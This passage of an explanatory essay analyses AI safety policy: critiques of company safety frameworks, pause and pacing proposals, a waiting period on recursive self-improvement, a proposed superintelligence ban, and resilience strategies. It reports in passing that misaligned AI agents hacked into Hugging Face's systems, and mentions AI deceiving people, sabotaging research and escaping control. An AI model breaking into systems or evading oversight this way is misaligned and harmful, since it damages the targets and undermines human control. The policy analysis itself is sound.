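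In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a harsher criticism, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They were writing for themselves, not for the whole institute. They examined five frameworks and argued that companies list the risks they can foresee but never estimate the total risk. They compared the problem to crossing a minefield, where a person must avoid the mines a detector finds and also allow for those it misses.

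Under one proposal, developers would estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, of failing to detect it, and of failing to contain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these chances are 5%, 10% and 10%, each assuming the previous steps succeeded. A dangerous ability would then go uncontained about 23% of the time. Only about nine of those 23 percentage points come from inadequate safeguards, so a framework that covers safeguards at length but barely addresses the other two failures would leave out most of the risk.

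Collman and colleagues also object to the way companies treat test results. When Anthropic wrote that its level 2 standard was appropriate for all its current models, they suggested it should have added "we believe". The complaint is partly about style, since readers know that a company's policy expresses its view. And a month after the essay appeared, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it did not trust its tests to show that the model was below the threshold.

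The point about unanticipated abilities has held up better. OpenAI underestimated a model and so left it unmonitored, and the model broke into another company's systems. Anthropic's 2026 policy answers part of the criticism by requiring an overall assessment of risk, but it does not require the assessment to include numbers.

Collman and colleagues argue that a developer should put a number on its uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and update it as understanding improves. This is their reply to the familiar objection that such numbers are unreliable, and it seems right for decisions about safeguards. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, outsiders had no way to tell whether it meant a 2% chance or a 60% chance. Either could justify stricter monitoring, but only the higher one would clearly justify a long and expensive delay.

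## Pauses, slowdowns and bans

Developers could respond to doubts about a model by making more capable ones more slowly or not at all, and governments could require them to. There are four main kinds of proposal, which require people to specify different things in advance:

| Proposal | What happens | What people have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | A developer stops if its model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready | The threshold, the test for it, and the safeguards that would end the pause |
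| General pause | Everyone stops, whatever their models can do | Which work has to stop, who has to stop it, and what would end the pause |
| Pacing | Development continues at a limited speed | The limit, and a way to measure speed or something that affects it |
| Ban on listed traits | Nobody may build or keep a system that has any of the traits | Each trait, how much of it is too much, and who decides |

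A general pause can start from wherever the technology is today, so it doesn't depend on recognising any particular ability. That appeals to people who doubt that anyone can say at what point AI becomes dangerous.

### From uncertainty to a pause

The argument for stopping now runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can say in advance at what level of ability AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.
2. Developers may not notice when a model reaches that level.
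3. The harm may be irreversible.
4. Stopping is feasible, and it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent.
5. Therefore developers should stop now.

Critics of the first premise can say that developers only need to know which models are safe, not where the danger begins. Many models have been in public use for years without causing a catastrophe, and a new model that is only slightly more capable is probably safe too. But this argument mainly supports increasing capabilities in small steps. A frontier model is more capable than any model with a long safety record, and faster progress widens that gap.

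OpenAI recognised within days that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, which is evidence against the second premise. But hacking ability is unusually easy to test, and OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

The harm so far has been reversible, and small incidents may give enough warning of larger ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that in six to 12 months, a similarly misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. People could probably recover from that, though with heavy losses. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would be a better example of irreversible harm, and the premise requires only that such an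 outcome be realistically possible.

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he expects the technology to bring great benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a delay could lead to avoidable deaths as well as financial losses.

The earlier rule for safeguards, p × L > C, assumes that a measure prevents the loss. A pause may only postpone it. If p is the chance of catastrophe without the pause and q is the chance with it, a pause is worthwhile when

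(p − q) × L > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $10 trillion, and that a one-year pause would cost $500 billion. If researchers use the year to lower the chance to 4%, the pause reduces the expected loss by $600 billion and is worthwhile. If they learn nothing, the pause prevents no loss. If a less careful rival takes the lead and the chance rises to 12%, the pause adds $200 billion to the expected loss.

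Supporters of a pause can reply that both parts of Amodei's objection are weaker than they look. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, says the American government could already make its companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation". Amodei himself thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research on current models could greatly reduce the risk, which would make q much lower than p.

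People can therefore accept the first two premises and still disagree about what to do. Amodei wants to slow down without stopping, the AI Futures Project wants to stop and negotiate, and others would put the effort into defences. They disagree mostly about how much extra time would improve safety, and whether rivals would use that time to catch up.

### Promises to pause at a threshold

Anthropic originally promised a conditional pause, which would take effect if its safeguards weren't ready. It dropped the promise in February 2026, mainly because of a collective-action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in limited circumstances that depend on its competitors.

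A simple game shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause, and one of them values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 2 | 1 |

Suppose an AI company values a joint pause at 3, continuing alone at 2, both companies continuing at 1 and pausing alone at 0. It would then rather do whatever its rival does. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability r, pausing is worth 3r on average and continuing is worth r + 1, so it should pause only if r is above one half. Better ways to check whether the rival has paused could be enough to persuade the company to pause too. But if continuing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the company would do better by continuing whatever its rival did, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

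AI companies' leaders often say their preferences are of the first kind. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. In February, the month Anthropic dropped its promise, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

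In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, the company said the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who has written about algorithms and society, told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine. His claim is hard to judge, because a company risks little by offering to stop if everyone else does when no agreement is in sight.

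The original promise also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Suppose the evidence supports any estimate from 30% to 70% that a model has crossed, and a pause would cost $1 billion a month. Without lying, the company could choose tests, an amount of elicitation and interpretations of ambiguous results that biased its estimate toward 30%.

Dropping the promise weakened this incentive. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, and the announcement did not oblige it to stop. Still, the company had said "not yet" in August, when its private estimate was just below the threshold, so the promise to pause can't have been the only reason for its reluctance to declare the threshold met. The drawback is that crossing a threshold now has weaker consequences. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and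 let someone outside the company decide when it applied, but that would not have solved the problem of stopping alone.

### Stopping everyone at once

In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

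"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but it did not specify how to measure power. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not have checked compliance with a rule based on that amount. Under a rule based on capabilities, a developer might have had to train a model to find out whether training it was allowed. GPT-4 was still a natural place to stop because it was the strongest model in public use, and the signatories could support a temporary halt there without agreeing on where the danger began.

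Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have done much with the extra months. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. He writes that studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the formula above, q would have been about the same as p. He now thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

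The AI Futures Project thinks this is a reason to pause now. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed and China's government seemed determined to race to superintelligence, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

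Lifland and colleagues suggest specifying such a pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. Auditors could check this without measuring any model's abilities. However, the rule would need further limits, because an outside customer could use the models to do AI research.

The most common objection to a domestic pause is that China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that the pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead were nine months and an American pause halved the speed of Chinese progress, China would catch up in 18 months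 instead of nine. Someone who thinks safety requires a pause of many years therefore has to get China to agree to one.

Lifland cites an international agreement drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025 as one possible model. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. The parties would track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. Because better algorithms would weaken the limit over time, the agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

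Such a limit on research is much harder to define than one on computing power. A cheaper way to train software for reading medical scans might also make frontier models cheaper to train. Inspectors would have to judge what a project could lead to, often before the researchers themselves knew. The drafters thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

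A pause that covers too little can create an overhang, which is a stock of unused computing power, methods or abilities that developers can use at once when a limit ends. Suppose, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, that developers triple their computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient each year. A two-year pause on training frontier models would then have very different results depending on what else stopped:

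| What continues during the pause | Effective computing power available at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Neither chip building nor research on algorithms | The same |
| Chip building only | 9 times |
| Both | 81 times |

In the last case, developers could go straight from a model at 1 to a model at 81. Without the pause, they would probably have built one at about 9 in between, and testers could have learned from it. The model at 81 would arrive no earlier than without the pause, and people would have two years to prepare for it, but they would have to do so by studying a much weaker model.

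Governments could reduce this problem by ending the pause gradually. If each new model could use at most four times the effective computing power of the one before it, developers would go from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and then 81. If the rule also set a minimum time between models, testers could examine each one before the next.

### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing because of AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and because of the Hugging Face incident. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He proposed giving the evaluators access similar to that of employees, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

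His November essay proposes more specific rules, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei notes that this covers a broad range of activities. AI companies have used models for years for routine work such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

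To draw a line between them, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his description of the wait as a "control rod" for the automation loop, like the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

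With this rule, nobody has to identify a dangerous ability or measure how much AI is speeding up research, but someone still has to define "significantly". If it means a gain of five points on a capability index, a company that improved its models by four points at a time might never have to wait. Requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that completed its waiting period could prevent this. Auditors would also have to decide which work improves capabilities, since a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning could serve both safety and capabilities research.

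A wait can delay later models by more than its own length. Suppose each new generation needs four months of research by the first model, and each model does research twice as fast as the one before. While a company waits to use a new model, it continues with the best one it is allowed to use. With a two-month wait, the schedule changes as follows:

| Model | Month it arrives without a wait | Month it arrives with a wait | Delay in months |
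|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Fourth | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Fifth | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Sixth | 7.75 | 11 | 3.25 |

The delay is smaller at first because research never stops. It grows because a slower model does the research for each generation, so the next generation also arrives later.

More realistic models show a similar effect. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland estimates that the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates rely on the same family of models, so their similarity is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland assumes, generously, that the wait would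 begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

These delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting adds about 2.1 days of delay when the wait is 60 days, compared with 2.6 when it is 14 days. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1 for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Lifland and colleagues had proposed in August that, for AI research, companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This would slow research and also delay when AI systems could sabotage that research or align their successors to themselves.

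Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure its weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and calls it "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In the AI Futures Project's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The effect is probably small partly because research continues during the delay, creating a small overhang of findings that Anthropic can use once training begins. Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things, since a six-week delay could erase much of a company's lead over a rival yet barely affect when someone first builds a dangerous model.

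The delay may still be worthwhile for its stated purpose. If thieves would otherwise have stolen the new model's weights in December, six weeks spent on security could prevent a lot of harm. Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the broader assumption that competent work and moderate caution can make the risk very small. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a few extra weeks or months would do little to reduce the risk.

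Lifland and colleagues also propose limiting how companies use their computing power. A government might require them to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would discourage them from using that share to develop valuable secrets. Auditors would then not have to judge whether each project really improved safety. The government would measure capabilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast. Because the index would only help set the percentages, an error in it would matter less than if a single score determined whether a company had to stop.

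In the long run, Lifland and colleagues would prefer a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors. Their example is a rule that companies must cause less than a 1% existential risk per month. A steady risk at that limit would add up to 11% over a year and 45% over five years. They concede that this system would take more preparation and might be difficult to run well, because assessing risk is subjective.

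### Banning the signs of superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

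*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This threshold is lower than what most people mean by the word. A system that only equalled people at 50 kinds of office work might qualify. The definition also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, so a regulator would have to judge how much better a model could become with new tools or further training. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a capability that nobody can safely test in full.

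The bill also bans systems that show any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) describes two of them, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more. All five leave important questions open:

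| Trait | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Whether automating part of the research is enough |
| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | How well defended the computers have to be |
| Can "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Whose chances have to improve, by how much and compared with what |
| Can deceive humans | Whether the model has to intend it, and how often it has to succeed |
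| Can modify its own functions | Whether editing its own tools counts, or only changing its weights |

On a broad reading, current systems have most of these traits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hacked into computers, and a model that can write a convincing lie can deceive somebody. Reason mainly objects that the bill would therefore outlaw AI that companies already use. It cites the sponsors' own announcement, which says today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

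The charge seems right about the wording. Supporters could answer that they want to stop AI before it becomes superintelligent, so the bill has to list traits that appear earlier. Early-warning thresholds work the same way, but warning signs normally lead to a mild response, and in this bill they trigger a ban. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. To fit that intention, the bill would have to specify how much of each trait is too much.

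Criminal penalties make vague wording a more serious problem. A company can revise its own framework when a word proves unclear, but a person facing prison has a strong claim to know beforehand what the law forbids. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague. *Reason* adds that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the ban covers possessing and funding a system as well as developing it. A developer might discover a forbidden trait only after training a model, and would then already possess an illegal system. A workable ban would need to give developers time to test, report and delete such a model without punishment.

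Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. This would avoid arguments about deception and weapons, but the bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the original bill uses the term only once and never defines it. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would forbid the routine work that Amodei describes. But if the ban covered only AI that builds its successor with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one employee approve each new model without examining it.

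### Preparing for harm instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", which will transform society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adopt it. They would respond to uncertainty differently, by putting most of the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their proposals include better cybersecurity and biosecurity, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

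Their case rests partly on how much harm each policy would do if its assumptions were wrong. Better defences against cyberattacks are useful whether AI improves quickly or slowly, and whether or not attackers use it. Strict limits on who may develop AI could do serious damage if the fears behind them were unfounded, for example by concentrating power in a few companies or governments. Such limits also become harder to enforce as models get cheaper to build, and a society that relied on them would be poorly prepared if even one dangerous model escaped control.

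In the earlier example with ten attempted attacks a year, a model raised the success rate from 0.1% to 1%. If better defences stopped nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, the rate would return to 0.1%, and nobody would have to know which model the attackers had used. But defences might take years to build, and the model might be available now. Defences also work best against harms that happen often enough for people to learn from them. If the first failure could be irreversible, resilience needs to be combined with some way to prevent that failure.

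Narayanan thinks human involvement can provide much of that protection. He expects that even if AI can do every well-defined research task, people will still have to do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. That would slow progress and leave people enough opportunities for oversight. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but output has risen only moderately.

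METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, which counts against part of Narayanan's argument. He could reply that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas he doubts that anyone can measure true scientific progress as it happens. But dangerous abilities such as hacking can also be well specified, so they might arrive quickly even if broader scientific progress does not.

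Narayanan accepts that a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could remove the human involvement he relies on. He considers this a more important and practical target for regulation than computing power, superintelligence or levels of harm. He therefore agrees with Amodei and Casar about what to regulate, though he disagrees with them about much else. People could support both a limit on closed loops and better defences, and the defences would still help if the limit failed.

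A paper from the research organisation RAND also starts from uncertainty about how AI will develop, but recommends keeping as many options open as possible. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarises its "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States in the newsletter *Import AI 473*. The government would invest in AI safety, learn more about frontier systems at home and abroad, prepare emergency plans, and develop technology for verifying possible agreements.

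Verification technology is especially useful because a government can develop it before deciding whether it wants a pause. Suppose it takes three years to build a reliable system for checking how other countries use their AI chips. If a government starts only when it sees a clear danger, it will have to spend those three years either continuing AI development or pausing and trusting its rivals to do the same. If it starts now and never needs a pause, it will have lost only the money it spent on the system.
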